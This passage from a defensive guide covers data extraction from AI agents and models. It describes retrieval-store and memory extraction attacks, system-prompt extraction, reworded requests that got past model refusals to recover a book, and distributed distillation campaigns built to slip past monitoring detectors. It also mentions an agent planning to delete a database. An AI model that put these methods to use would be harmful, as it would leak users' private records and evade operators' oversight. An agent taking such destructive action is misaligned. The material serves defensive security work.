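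| API accounts created since 31 August can't edit certain earlier context with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 | Changing the conversation around a trace | Software that rewrites old messages may need changes |
| A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning | Asking for the trace directly or indirectly | The classifier may block a legitimate request |
| Bans and usage caps | Repeating the attempt at scale | Anthropic may restrict the wrong account |
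| Charges for some blocked requests since 24 September | Trying many variations cheaply | A customer may pay for a request that got no answer |

The limit on editing especially affects agents. A long run can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so developers often shorten or summarise old messages. If the provider forbids changes to those messages, developers have to manage the history some other way. KultureGeek reports that some integrations had to adapt to how Anthropic now preserves reasoning.

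Anthropic says its safety system has a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent and is "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons", according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to single requests, false positives matter more for agents than for chat, because an agent sends a request at every step. If the rate were exactly 0.1 per cent and errors were independent, a run of 50 requests would have a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block. The true figure may be much lower, since most agents never ask for anything that resembles a reasoning trace. But an agent that explains its decisions to auditors might trigger the system more often than average.

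The charges apply to certain requests that Anthropic blocks before the model responds, and only where it believes the filter's error rate is below 0.1 per cent. Charging makes sense against a collector who sends thousands of variations to find one that works, but it's harder to justify when a customer's legitimate request is blocked by mistake. Anthropic could refund charges for wrongful blocks, if customers had a quick way to dispute them.

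Anthropic says it banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign starting, and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It probably believes the traffic was harmful, since it gave up that much revenue, but this doesn't show how well the defences work.

The fall of 90 to 99 per cent is in reasoning tokens, which Anthropic says distillers now extract at a rate "10 to 100 times lower" than before. If distillers had been taking a billion reasoning tokens a month, they would still get between 10 million and 100 million a month, or 5,000 to 50,000 traces of 2,000 tokens each. That could be enough for a useful training set, though building a large one would take much longer.

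Anthropic measured extraction on its own platform, and no independent party has checked the figure. The company can count only the extraction it recognises, so if some collectors switched to a method its classifiers miss, the count would fall even though extraction continued. Collectors may also have moved to another provider. A collector who rebuilds traces from summaries, as Javaheri and colleagues did, takes no hidden reasoning tokens, so a count of those tokens would not include this collection. An outside auditor could test whether the changes worked by training some student models on everything collectors can still obtain and others on what was available before the changes, then comparing the two groups.

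### What users and researchers lose

O'Shei argues that providers shouldn't hide reasoning by default. He says users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did in a long, complicated task. He admits that a trace is not always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A developer who reads that an agent plans to delete a database to get rid of an error can stop it before it acts.

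An operator that can't see the trace can still see the tool calls. The shop's server runs every lookup and refund, so it can record each one and require staff to approve the expensive ones. This would catch the attempt to delete the database. It would help less with an agent that makes a series of individually reasonable calls for a bad reason, which is when a trace is most useful.

Providers compromise by showing summaries, which may be enough for ordinary debugging. If a summary shows that the agent applied the discount rule for a different country, a developer knows where to look. But she can't compare the summary with the full trace, so she can't tell whether it omits a warning sign. More detailed summaries would help her, but they would also help an expander rebuild the reasoning. The provider could avoid some of this conflict by checking full traces itself and alerting the customer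 to suspicious ones, though the customer would have to trust the provider's judgement about its own model.

Outside researchers face a harder problem because they often need to test that judgement. Javaheri and colleagues needed the real traces to check whether summaries protect reasoning. They got them from Claude and GPT-5 mini through a security flaw that researchers had disclosed to the providers. Google had already fixed the flaw in Gemini, so their paper has no full-trace comparison for that model. Fixing such flaws protects the model's reasoning but also makes the provider's claims about it harder to check.

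Controlled access would be better than relying on flaws. A provider could give approved researchers full traces for a fixed set of questions, log their use, and forbid training commercial models on them. A researcher studying whether a model hides its intentions might need a few hundred traces, far fewer than most distillers want, so a volume limit would keep the risk low. To keep the provider from excluding its critics, an independent body could choose the researchers, and the provider could object only on stated security grounds.

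## Restricting the records, memories and instructions an agent can disclose

Hiding a reasoning trace doesn't protect the material the model reasoned about, because the model can repeat that material in its answer. If a staff note about an earlier refund claim is in the model's context (all the text it reads before replying), a customer may be able to get the agent to quote, summarise or translate it.

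An operator should assume that an agent may disclose anything in its context, and should restrict what enters the context before filtering the output. A database enforces permissions with code that applies the same rule every time, but a language model reads the system prompt, the customer's message and the order record as one sequence of tokens, so an instruction to keep a note confidential only makes disclosure less likely. OpenAI considers instructions alone a weak defence.

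### Documents in the retrieval store

When an agent searches its retrieval store, it adds the passages it finds to the context. A collector can write a request whose first part steers the search towards documents he hasn't seen and whose second part tells the model to repeat what the search found. He then repeats the request with a different first part each time to extract more of the store.

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks of this kind. Each attack had 200 queries, each retrieving up to five documents, so an attack could obtain at most 1,000 documents. On a collection of 577,401 emails from the energy company Enron, the best attack obtained 88.3 per cent of that maximum when the system ran on Gemini 3 Flash and 83.2 per cent when it ran on GPT-5.1.

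Those 800 or 900 emails are a tiny part of Enron's archive, but they would be a larger share of most support agents' stores, which are much smaller. The same attack got GPT-5.1 to reveal about 440 documents from a medical collection of 3,633, or 12 per cent. In a longer test, the attack's coverage reached 47.0 per cent after 1,000 queries and 83.7 per cent after 6,000. A rival shop could send 6,000 queries in a month at 200 a day.

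The team found that it could predict the leak by multiplying two numbers:

share leaked ≈ (share of queries that make the model repeat documents) × (share of the maximum that the search retrieves)

For GPT-5.1 and the Enron emails, the numbers were 99.0 and 85.7 per cent, and their product, 84.8 per cent, is close to the measured leak of 83.2 per cent. When the same attack targeted DeepSeek-V3, the search still retrieved 75.4 per cent of the maximum, but the model repeated documents on only 12.0 per cent of queries, and the leak fell to 6.8 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 was still vulnerable to another attack with different wording, which extracted 64.4 per cent.

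An operator has little control over how readily a model repeats text, but much more over what the search can retrieve. Switching to a better model may make leaks worse, because among the models Zhang and colleagues tested, those that followed instructions more reliably also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of 0.578.

Answering from a retrieval store is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tested four defences on medical conversations, emails, a Harry Potter text and a Pokémon encyclopedia. The defences were a classifier that blocked suspicious queries, a minimum similarity between the question and each retrieved document, a system prompt that forbade disclosure, and an instruction to summarise documents instead of quoting them.

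The similarity threshold gave the strongest protection, because many attacks use odd text that doesn't closely match any document. A threshold of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, cut what nearly all the attacks could retrieve to almost nothing, but it also made the search miss many more of the documents that honest users needed. The classifier blocked most attacks but not IKEA, an attack that asks ordinary-looking questions and never requests a verbatim copy. IKEA gets less text per question, since the model answers in its own words, but a paraphrase of a shop's returns policy would be enough for a rival.

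None of these defences checks whether the requester is allowed to read the document. The shop should label each document with the people allowed to see it and search only those open to the person asking. It should apply the labels before the search ranks anything, so that a forbidden document can't influence the result. For a support agent, the simplest version is a separate document store containing only published policies, so that a collector who copies all of it gets only what is already on the website.

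### Memories of other users

Many agents save past requests and their solutions, then look up similar ones when a new request arrives. If all users share one memory, one user's request can bring another user's words into the agent's context.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an attack called MEXTRA on two agents running on GPT-4o, each with 200 past queries stored in memory. One agent helped clinicians search health records, and the other shopped on a simulated website. With 30 automatically written prompts, MEXTRA recovered 50 different queries from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The attacker needed to know only what kind of work each agent did.

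The health agent retrieved four memories for each request and the shopping agent three, so 30 prompts could have exposed at most 120 queries from the health agent and 90 from the shopping agent. MEXTRA extracted 42 per cent of the health agent's maximum and 29 per cent of the shopping agent's. More queries leaked when an agent retrieved more memories per request or stored more of them, although a larger memory leaked a smaller share of its contents. The health agent leaked 31 queries from a memory of 50 and 59 from a memory of 500.

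The shopping agent could only search and click, not write messages to its user, so the researchers had it type other people's queries into the website's search box. An agent can therefore leak text even if it has no chat window.

Both agents kept every user's history in one place. The researchers suggested separating memories by user and session but didn't test it, so the numbers come from agents without that protection. The shop can add it by storing each memory under the customer's identity and searching only the logged-in customer's memories. If the agent works better with examples of solved cases, staff can write some about invented customers.

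Keeping users' memories separate doesn't prevent every leak. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes SPORE, an attack by an outside tool the agent uses. The agent reads the user's own memories while deciding what to send to the tool, and a malicious tool can induce it to include them. SPORE extracted up to 80.0 per cent of the stored records when users could set off the attack any number of times, and 47.0 per cent when they set it off only 20 times. In services with many users, the tool's login procedure could also link the records to a particular person.

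In this case, the tool's supplier collects the data, and the person sending requests is the victim. But the leak has the same cause, since the memories were in the context when the agent wrote its tool call. The shop should connect only tools it has reviewed and have its server build each call from approved fields. A parcel-tracking tool needs a tracking number, not a summary of the customer's earlier complaints.

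### The system prompt and tool definitions

The system prompt and tool definitions are in the context of every request, so every user has a chance to extract them.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder extraction becomes as agents grow more complicated in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*. They assembled 150 system prompts, ranging from character descriptions of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000 tokens with tools, procedures and safety rules. An older attack recovered the long, structured prompts less accurately than the short ones. It also did worse when the researchers returned only the final answer, without the reasoning and tool calls, which is another reason for the shop to remove them.

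The team then built a stronger attack that reconstructs a prompt section by section. They tried it on a GPT-4o chatbot and on six agents that operate phones, websites or computers by clicking and typing. On the agents, it reproduced the prompts' text 12.2 per cent better on average than earlier attacks. When the researchers ran a service on the recovered prompt, its behaviour matched the original's 34.3 per cent better. The rival shop would care more about behaviour, because a prompt that handles returns the same way is as useful to it as a perfect copy.

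The recovered prompts also helped with later attacks, such as prompt injection, and on this measure the new method improved on earlier ones by 30.5 per cent. This supports OWASP's view that exposed instructions make other attacks more effective, although the figure compares extraction methods and doesn't measure how many more attacks would succeed against a particular shop.

In *Just Ask* (2026), researchers asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own system prompt and those of the smaller agents it directs. They then compared one of the extracted prompts with the text in the software package that Anthropic distributes, a check that most extraction studies lack. The wording differed, but the instructions were the same. Anyone could have read that prompt by unpacking the software, so Anthropic can't have been relying on its secrecy.

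Some developers publish their system prompts. This lets customers and researchers check what an agent has been told to do, and discourages staff from putting anything embarrassing or dangerous in the prompt. Keeping a prompt private may also give less protection than its owner hopes. Li and colleagues took some of the commercial prompts they used from public collections of leaked ones, and a rival can work out much of a returns policy by asking the agent about it.

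Keeping the prompt secret still has some value. It takes the shop almost no effort, it slows attackers down, and a prompt that took months to refine may be worth hiding from a competitor. The shop can reasonably keep its prompt private as long as publishing it would not create a security problem. It would create one if the prompt contained a password, an API key or the exact score at which a refund claim triggers a fraud check.

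### Text memorised in training

A model can also disclose text that isn't in its context, because training stores some passages almost word for word in its weights. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got an early version of ChatGPT to output pieces of its training data. The longest was a little over 4,000 characters.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered far longer passages in August and September 2025. They gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked for the next part. If a model continued correctly, they kept asking it to go on. Two of the models refused at first, so the team sent many altered versions of the request until one worked. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

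| Model | Had to overcome a refusal first | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The team counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, so chance can't explain the matches. As a control, they tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting the models' training data, and all four models failed to continue it. The table isn't a fair ranking of the models, because the team used different settings for each. It also shows an extreme case, because the team mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book. Developers have since replaced all four models.

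The shop can rely on its supplier to deal with the model's memorized text of Harry Potter, but it has to worry about any model it trains further on its own data. If it trains a model on customers' emails, it can't set permissions on an email memorized in the weights, because every user's queries run on the same weights. An email that appears once is probably much harder to recover than a novel that appears all over the web, but the shop has no simple way to prove that the email can't be recovered.

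The safest fix is to keep personal data out of training. The shop can teach the model its tone and procedures from invented conversations and leave facts about customers in the database, where it can check permissions and delete records. If it must use real emails, it should first remove names, addresses, order numbers and duplicates.

### Repairs, from the database to the reply

The shop should fix database access first. The model currently fills in the order number, so a customer who gets the model to enter somebody else's number receives that person's record, much as Carroll and Curry got other people's records at McHire.

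An order-lookup tool should take the customer's identity from the login token, which the server has already checked. The database then returns an order only if it belongs to that customer. The model doesn't supply the identity, so prompts can't change it. OpenAI recommends tying each task to the user who started it and exchanging that task's token for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and one kind of action. It also advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which here means inside the order database.

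The next fix is to send the agent fewer fields. To tell a customer whether she can return her boots, the agent needs the order's status and delivery date. The app can fetch the picture of the boots directly. Calculating the refund for the socks requires prices, but a separate tool can do that on the server and send the agent only the result, $10.

Limiting how many orders the tool returns per request helps protect the shop if a programmer breaks the permission check during an update. Without a limit, one request could release all 40,000 orders. With a limit of five, a collector would need 8,000 requests, which the shop is much more likely to notice.

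| Part of the order tool | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One login for the whole database | The customer's, taken from her login |
| Input from the model | Any order number | An order on the customer's own account |
| Fields returned | The whole record | Status and delivery date |
| Rows returned | No limit | Five at most |
| Error | The database's own message | "We can't find that order on your account" |

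Once the tool is safe, the shop should keep the agent's memories of each customer separate and remove secrets from its system prompt. It can move the rule about offering a voucher before a refund into a program that checks the order and returns what the agent may offer that customer. The customer may still discover the voucher by asking, but she can't read the conditions for all the other offers. Passwords and keys belong in a credential manager that attaches them to tool calls without showing them to the model.

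The shop can also limit the model's replies to a fixed format. For a question about an order, the model could fill in a schema with three fields: a decision ("accepted", "refused" or "ask staff"), a number of days, and a reason chosen from a list. The app then turns these into a sentence such as "Yes, you have 18 days left". None of these fields can hold the text of a staff note, but adding even one free-text field would let the model disclose such text again, as the shopping agent's search box showed.

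Customers also ask questions that no fixed list covers, such as whether boots with a scuffed heel count as worn. The agent can answer these freely, as long as its context contains only published policies and the customer's own words. It doesn't need the order tool for a question about policy, and Google recommends adjusting an agent's permissions to each request in this way.

When someone requests another person's order, the tool should return the same error message, after the same delay, as it would for an order that doesn't exist.

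After these repairs, a customer might still get the model to ignore all its instructions, but she would get only the status and delivery dates of her own orders, a published returns policy and a system prompt without secrets. Somebody who steals her password would get the same information, so the shop also has to protect its customers' accounts.

### Output filters as the last layer

An output filter checks a reply before the customer receives it. Many filters look for known strings, such as the text of a confidential document, or for patterns, such as the 16 digits of a payment card. These filters take little computation, and they work well on API keys because a thief can't use a key unless every character is right.

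Ordinary sentences can change form without losing their meaning. If the staff note reads "Customer claimed a refund for worn boots in March", a filter that searches for this sentence will miss "She tried to send back used footwear this spring". It will also miss a French translation, or the original sentence in an encoding such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The recipient can easily recover the information the shop wanted to protect from any of these.

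Filters that measure overlap instead of requiring an exact match have a similar weakness. ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap, is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Li and colleagues used it to compare altered versions of an instruction with the original, which told an agent to read a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that told the agent to refuse these tasks scored 84 out of 100 because it reused nearly every word. A version that kept the meaning but changed the wording and layout scored 27. A filter that blocked any text scoring above 50 would stop the false version and release the accurate one.

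Zhang and colleagues tested a filter with that threshold, together with a classifier that examined incoming requests. The classifier alone reduced the leak from five of the six existing attacks to below 1 per cent of the maximum, and from the sixth to 2.0 per cent. When the team disguised the request for documents as part of a harmless-looking task, up to 59.6 per cent leaked past the classifier alone, and up to 30.0 per cent leaked with both defences on. The filter was worth having because it roughly halved the leak from the most successful attacks, but the store was still not secure.

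Another language model can check the meaning of a reply and catch many paraphrases and translations, but it makes every reply slower and more expensive, and it can make mistakes. A strict filter also blocks legitimate answers. If a customer asks for the exact wording of the returns policy, a good reply will match the stored document almost completely. The shop can reduce this problem by filtering only for material that no customer should ever receive, such as keys, supplier prices and staff notes. If any of this material appears in a draft reply, staff should find out how it got into the context, because the filter may miss it next time.

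### When permitted answers combine

An agent can leak information even when every answer it gives is allowed. Suppose the shop gives its managers an agent that reports average salaries but won't reveal any one person's salary. A manager asks for the average salary of a team of ten and gets 52,000. He then asks for the average without Maria and gets 51,000. The ten earn 520,000 in total and the other nine earn 459,000, so he can work out that Maria earns 61,000.

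A common defence is to set a minimum group size. The agent might refuse to give an average for fewer than five people, which prevents a manager from asking about Maria alone. But the groups of ten and nine both pass this test. The shop also has to refuse a question if its group differs from an earlier one by fewer than five people. It has to remember every manager's earlier questions, because two managers could ask one question each and compare the answers.

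The shop can more easily allow only fixed groups, such as whole departments, and update the averages twice a year, but managers then can't choose their own groups. Comparing a department's averages before and after one person joins would also reveal that person's salary, so the shop could wait until at least five people have joined or left before publishing a new figure.

Combined answers can also reveal that a document exists. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes an attacker who has a copy of a document and wants to know whether an agent's retrieval store contains it. He asks a few questions about its details. If the document is in the store, the search will probably find it and the answers will contain its precise facts. Otherwise, the agent will guess or say that it doesn't know. A former employee could use this to check whether the shop had adopted a draft policy he remembers. Group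 sizes don't prevent this, but a search limited to documents the requester may read would not find the draft.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what answers reveal about any one person. The database adds random noise to each result, and the noise has to be large enough to hide whether a particular person's record was in the data or had been replaced by another. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results:

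Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Changing Maria's record can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely if ε is 0.1, and at most 2.72 times as likely if ε is 1. A manager who sees the result can therefore learn only a limited amount about her salary, whatever else he knows.

To decide how much noise to add, the shop calculates how much one person's data could change the true answer. If salaries lie between 0 and 100,000, replacing one of ten people can change the average by at most 10,000. The usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, whose scale is that maximum change divided by ε. If ε is 1, the reported average salary would differ from the true one by an average of 10,000.

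To find Maria's salary by subtraction, the manager has to multiply one noisy average by ten and the other by nine, which also multiplies the noise. His estimate would have a standard deviation of 200,000, so he would learn almost nothing about a salary of 61,000. However, an honest manager who only wants to know what the team earns on average would also get a poor answer. In a company of 1,000 people, one person can move the average by only 100, so the typical error falls to 100. Differential privacy therefore works much better for large groups than for small ones.

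The protection also weakens with each new answer. If the database adds fresh noise each time, a manager can repeat his question and average the answers, as collectors did with noisy logits. The values of ε add up, so twenty answers at 0.1 each give a total of 2. The shop has to set a maximum total for the data and stop answering new questions when it reaches that limit. All managers have to share one limit because they can share their answers, so one who asks many questions may use it up for everyone. The shop can reach the limit more slowly by saving each noisy answer and returning it whenever somebody repeats the question.

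Developers can apply the same idea to training by limiting how much each example changes the model's weights and adding noise to the changes. *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), a survey of agent research, lists differential privacy among the protections against data extraction. Differential privacy would make any single customer's email harder to recover from a model, but it usually makes the model's answers somewhat worse. It can't protect an order lookup, because a customer who asks when her boots arrived needs the real date.

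If the shop protects answers with differential privacy, the database has to add the noise before the figure reaches the model. If the agent receives ten exact salaries and an instruction to report only a noisy average, a manager can ask it for the exact salaries.

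## Limiting volume and detecting collection across many accounts

The repairs to the order tool restrict what a customer can get from one request. But a collector can send many requests, so the shop also has to limit how much he can gather over a day or a month, and detect when he spreads his requests across many accounts.

### How long a collection takes

An operator can estimate how long a collector needs to copy N records:

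days = N / (records per reply × replies per account per day × accounts)

Suppose the shop has not yet repaired its order tool, so any customer can look up any order, and each account can get 100 replies a day. Copying all 40,000 orders would take:

| Orders per reply | One account | 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 days | 0.4 days (under ten hours) |
| 5 | 80 days | 1.6 days |
| 1 | 400 days | 8 days |

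Cutting the reply from 20 orders to one makes the collection 20 times slower, but the collector can more than offset that by opening 50 accounts, which makes it 50 times faster. The shop chooses the first two numbers in the formula's denominator, but the collector chooses the third, the number of accounts, so a rate limit only slows him down and can't replace a permission check. Once the tool returns only a customer's own orders, 50 accounts that have never bought anything get nothing, however long they keep sending requests.

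The formula gives the shortest possible time because it assumes that no reply repeats a record. A collector who can request order numbers in sequence comes close to that time, but one who searches a retrieval store gets more repeats as their copy grows, so their collection slows down.

Volume limits matter most where permission checks can't help. The shop's support staff can open any order, so a thief with a stolen staff login passes every check. If staff normally open about 60 orders a day and the shop stops each login at 100, the thief needs 400 days to copy the database, which gives the shop a long time to notice. Permission checks don't stop the rival shop from copying the agent's behaviour either. With a limit of 100 replies a day per account, the rival could collect its 10,000 replies in 100 days from one account, or in two days from 50.

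### What to count

Most rate limits count requests, but a collector can put twenty questions in one message. An operator can count other things as well:

| Quantity | What the limit slows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | A long series of separate questions | Many questions in one message |
| Output tokens | Collection of long answers for training | Short facts, such as delivery dates |
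| Distinct records | Copying of a database or document store | Copying of behaviour |
| Tool calls | Requests that make the agent do many lookups | Questions the agent answers without a tool |
| Spending | Expensive use of any kind | Collectors with large budgets |

The shop can use its logs to set limits. If 99 out of 100 customers send fewer than 12 messages a day, a limit of 30 will rarely affect an honest customer, and the rival will need about eleven months to collect 10,000 replies from one account. For orders, the shop should count distinct records instead of lookups, so that a customer who asks about the same late parcel ten times doesn't use up her allowance. Customers pay nothing for the agent, so a spending limit would have to be based on what each account costs the shop.

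A request limit's period matters as much as its number, so an operator who wants to slow collection needs daily and monthly limits as well as per-second ones. Security Arsenal's *AA26-251a* (2026), a security vendor's guide to the American agencies' advisory on distillation, includes server settings that allow 10 requests per second from each network address. This protects a server from overload, but it still allows each address 864,000 requests a day. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and it could have stayed within this limit by using four addresses.

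Security Arsenal also blocks any program that identifies itself as one of several common scripting libraries, although it lists legitimate integrations as a likely source of false alarms. The shop's public API exists for such integrations, so this setting would block its partners.

### Why limits on single accounts fail

Large collectors seldom depend on one account. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes how proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from real customers. In February 2026, Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

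The September report counts the traffic that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, Xiaomi and Moonshot. Lawfare describes a letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic gave an earlier count for Alibaba, and Tom's Hardware reports OpenAI's count for the peak of its July case. Dividing the requests by accounts and days gives these averages:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
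|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 850 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | Under 6 |
| OpenAI's July case, at its peak | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 | About 2 |

A limit of 100 requests a day would have reduced Alibaba's peak but not the other averages. Moonshot's accounts sent about 56 requests each in ten days, and the users in OpenAI's case sent about four each in two days, fewer than many people send in one sitting. Some accounts may have sent far more than the average. The relayed requests are also a small part of the 23 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot between May and July, so Moonshot's other accounts may have been busier.

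The Moonshot case would be hard to spot even for someone reading the requests. Anthropic says Moonshot showed its customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot's customers had written the questions for their own purposes, so the questions were as varied as those of any other customers.

An operator can apply a limit to something larger than an account, and Security Arsenal sensibly recommends limits by payment method, device and network. Each choice has its own weakness:

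| The limit applies to | How a collector avoids it | Honest users it may block |
|---|---|---|
| One account | Opening more accounts | Heavy users |
| One payment method | Virtual or stolen cards | Families and small firms that share a card |
| One organisation | Shell companies and stolen keys | Large customers with many staff |
| One network address | Proxies that use home internet connections | Students or phone users who share an address |
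| A group of linked accounts | Keeping the accounts' traits different | Anyone the operator links by mistake |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual cards, so simple limits by network or payment method would have failed. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a single pool may serve more than one collector.

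Some collectors avoid the endpoint's limits by getting the answers from somebody else. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. It also says that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to harvest its customers' exchanges. The shop's chat widget has a similar weakness, because a partner that carries it on its website may be able to save every reply. No rate limit would reveal this, so the shop should forbid it in the partner's contract.

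### Signs of coordinated collection

Low limits can't stop a network of accounts that each send few requests, so the operator has to look for what the accounts have in common. The most useful sign is a repeated prompt structure. Anthropic says Alibaba added the same fixed text to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. In its February disclosure, Anthropic described variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. The rival shop might ask whether a customer can return boots after 12 days without a receipt, then repeat the question with a different product and number of days. If the operator's software replaces products and numbers with blanks, thousands of these messages become identical.

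A collector's questions also tend to cover a narrow range of subjects. Ordinary customers ask about sizes, discounts and late parcels, so an account that asks only about exceptions to the returns policy and never mentions an order of its own is unusual.

Timing can also reveal a collector. A program can ask a question every seven minutes, day and night, while a person has to stop to sleep. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, which suggested that software was dividing one job among them.

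The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to compare each account's use with its subscription, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can and for accounts with the throughput of a whole enterprise. The agencies say that Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A subscription priced for one person shows unusually heavy use when several people share it all day. Most new customers try a service out before relying on it, whereas a proxy network already has work waiting when it opens an account.

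Honest customers can show all these signs at once. A partner about to launch a website might open ten accounts on one card, send templated test questions all night, and reach its limit on the first day. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out that large companies' AI workloads can look like distillation, so high volume alone doesn't prove abuse.

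### How well detectors work

Early detectors analysed one account at a time. PRADA, which Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measured how far each new query was from the account's earlier ones and raised an alarm when the distances formed an unnatural pattern. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, adapted PRADA to language-model queries and tested it on batches of 1,500 queries. This version caught 77.8 per cent of the batches that contained only attack queries and wrongly flagged 7.3 per cent of the batches of legitimate queries.

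Liu and colleagues did better by comparing each new batch, which may come from one account or many, with batches of past honest queries. Their software turns each query into a vector, as a retrieval store does, and measures the difference between two batches with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

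If both batches contain the same mixture of questions, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.3 among the shop's usual questions, 0.6 among the rival's questions about returns, and 0.25 between the two batches. The result is 0.3 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.4. The operator sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with one another, which requires no examples of attacks.

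This detector wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of honest batches and caught every batch made up entirely of attack queries. When attack queries made up 5 per cent of a batch (75 out of 1,500), it caught 59.0 per cent of the batches. However, many of the honest queries came from fixed collections, such as film reviews and reading-comprehension questions, which are more uniform than a real endpoint's traffic.

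*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports the results of an MMD test on real conversations with ChatGPT. The test had a false alarm rate of 11.6 per cent, against a target of 1 per cent, and caught 60 per cent of campaigns that used generated maths problems. Operators should therefore measure a detector's error rate on their own traffic before relying on a published rate.

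Khilar, an independent researcher, simulated campaigns by placing 50 colluding accounts among real users. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each, so no single account looked busy. Detectors that judged accounts individually caught almost none of the campaigns. Khilar's most robust detector flags groups of accounts whose questions all depart from the usual mixture in the same direction. In a final test on 17 weeks of conversations not used to design it, the detector caught every campaign that used a maths dataset, with a false alarm rate of 1.9 per cent. When the accounts sent half maths problems and half ordinary prompts, it caught between 50 and 96 per cent of campaigns, depending on how Khilar grouped the users.

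The colluding accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of the users in these tests. When they made up 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably without too many false alarms. If the rival opened 50 accounts among the shop's 5,000 customers, they would make up about 1 per cent of the total. Khilar monitored only users who ask at least ten questions a week, and the rival's share of that group would be higher. Even so, the shop couldn't count on catching the rival from its questions alone.

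A patient collector can also corrupt the record of normal use. When Khilar let a campaign grow slowly during the weeks used to set the alarm threshold, the best detector's detection rate fell from 98 to 32 per cent. An operator can notice this drift more easily by keeping an old, unchanged copy of the reference traffic to compare with the current one.

Some collection may be impossible to distinguish from honest use, because honest people coordinate too. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems. Suppose a group of honest users who behave exactly like the collectors appears in a share π of weeks, and the operator accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. Khilar shows that any detector is then subject to this limit:

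share of campaigns detected ≤ α / π

If the honest group appears in 20 per cent of weeks, an operator that accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks can catch at most 5 per cent of the campaigns. In Khilar's tests, an honest team that ran a standard maths test from ten accounts set off the detectors about as often as distillation did. Relays like Moonshot's may be just as hard to tell from ordinary use, since they forward ordinary users' requests, but Khilar didn't simulate one.

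Disguising prompts to avoid detection can make the collected data less useful for training. In Khilar's experiments, campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small student model at most 42 per cent as much as an undisguised campaign did, because ordinary-looking prompts teach less maths. Khilar measured this on one student with 360 million parameters and one maths test. Another student, which already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format, improved just as much from disguised prompts.

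Timing can link accounts even when their questions look ordinary. Khilar's *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives the example of eight programs that share 40 accounts. Each program waits for an answer, then sends its next request through the next account on a shared list. At most eight accounts are busy at any moment, and the number stays steady because a new request soon follows each finished one. Forty independent people would produce a much less regular total. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

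R = (variance of the total number of requests in progress) / (sum of the variances for the separate accounts)

R is about 1 for independent users and below 1 for accounts that take turns. Other measures detect other ways of sharing accounts. Once an operator has identified a fifth of a campaign's accounts by other means, timing could help it find the rest. For several kinds of account-sharing software, a randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen unrelated one 92 to 100 per cent of the time within 20 minutes.

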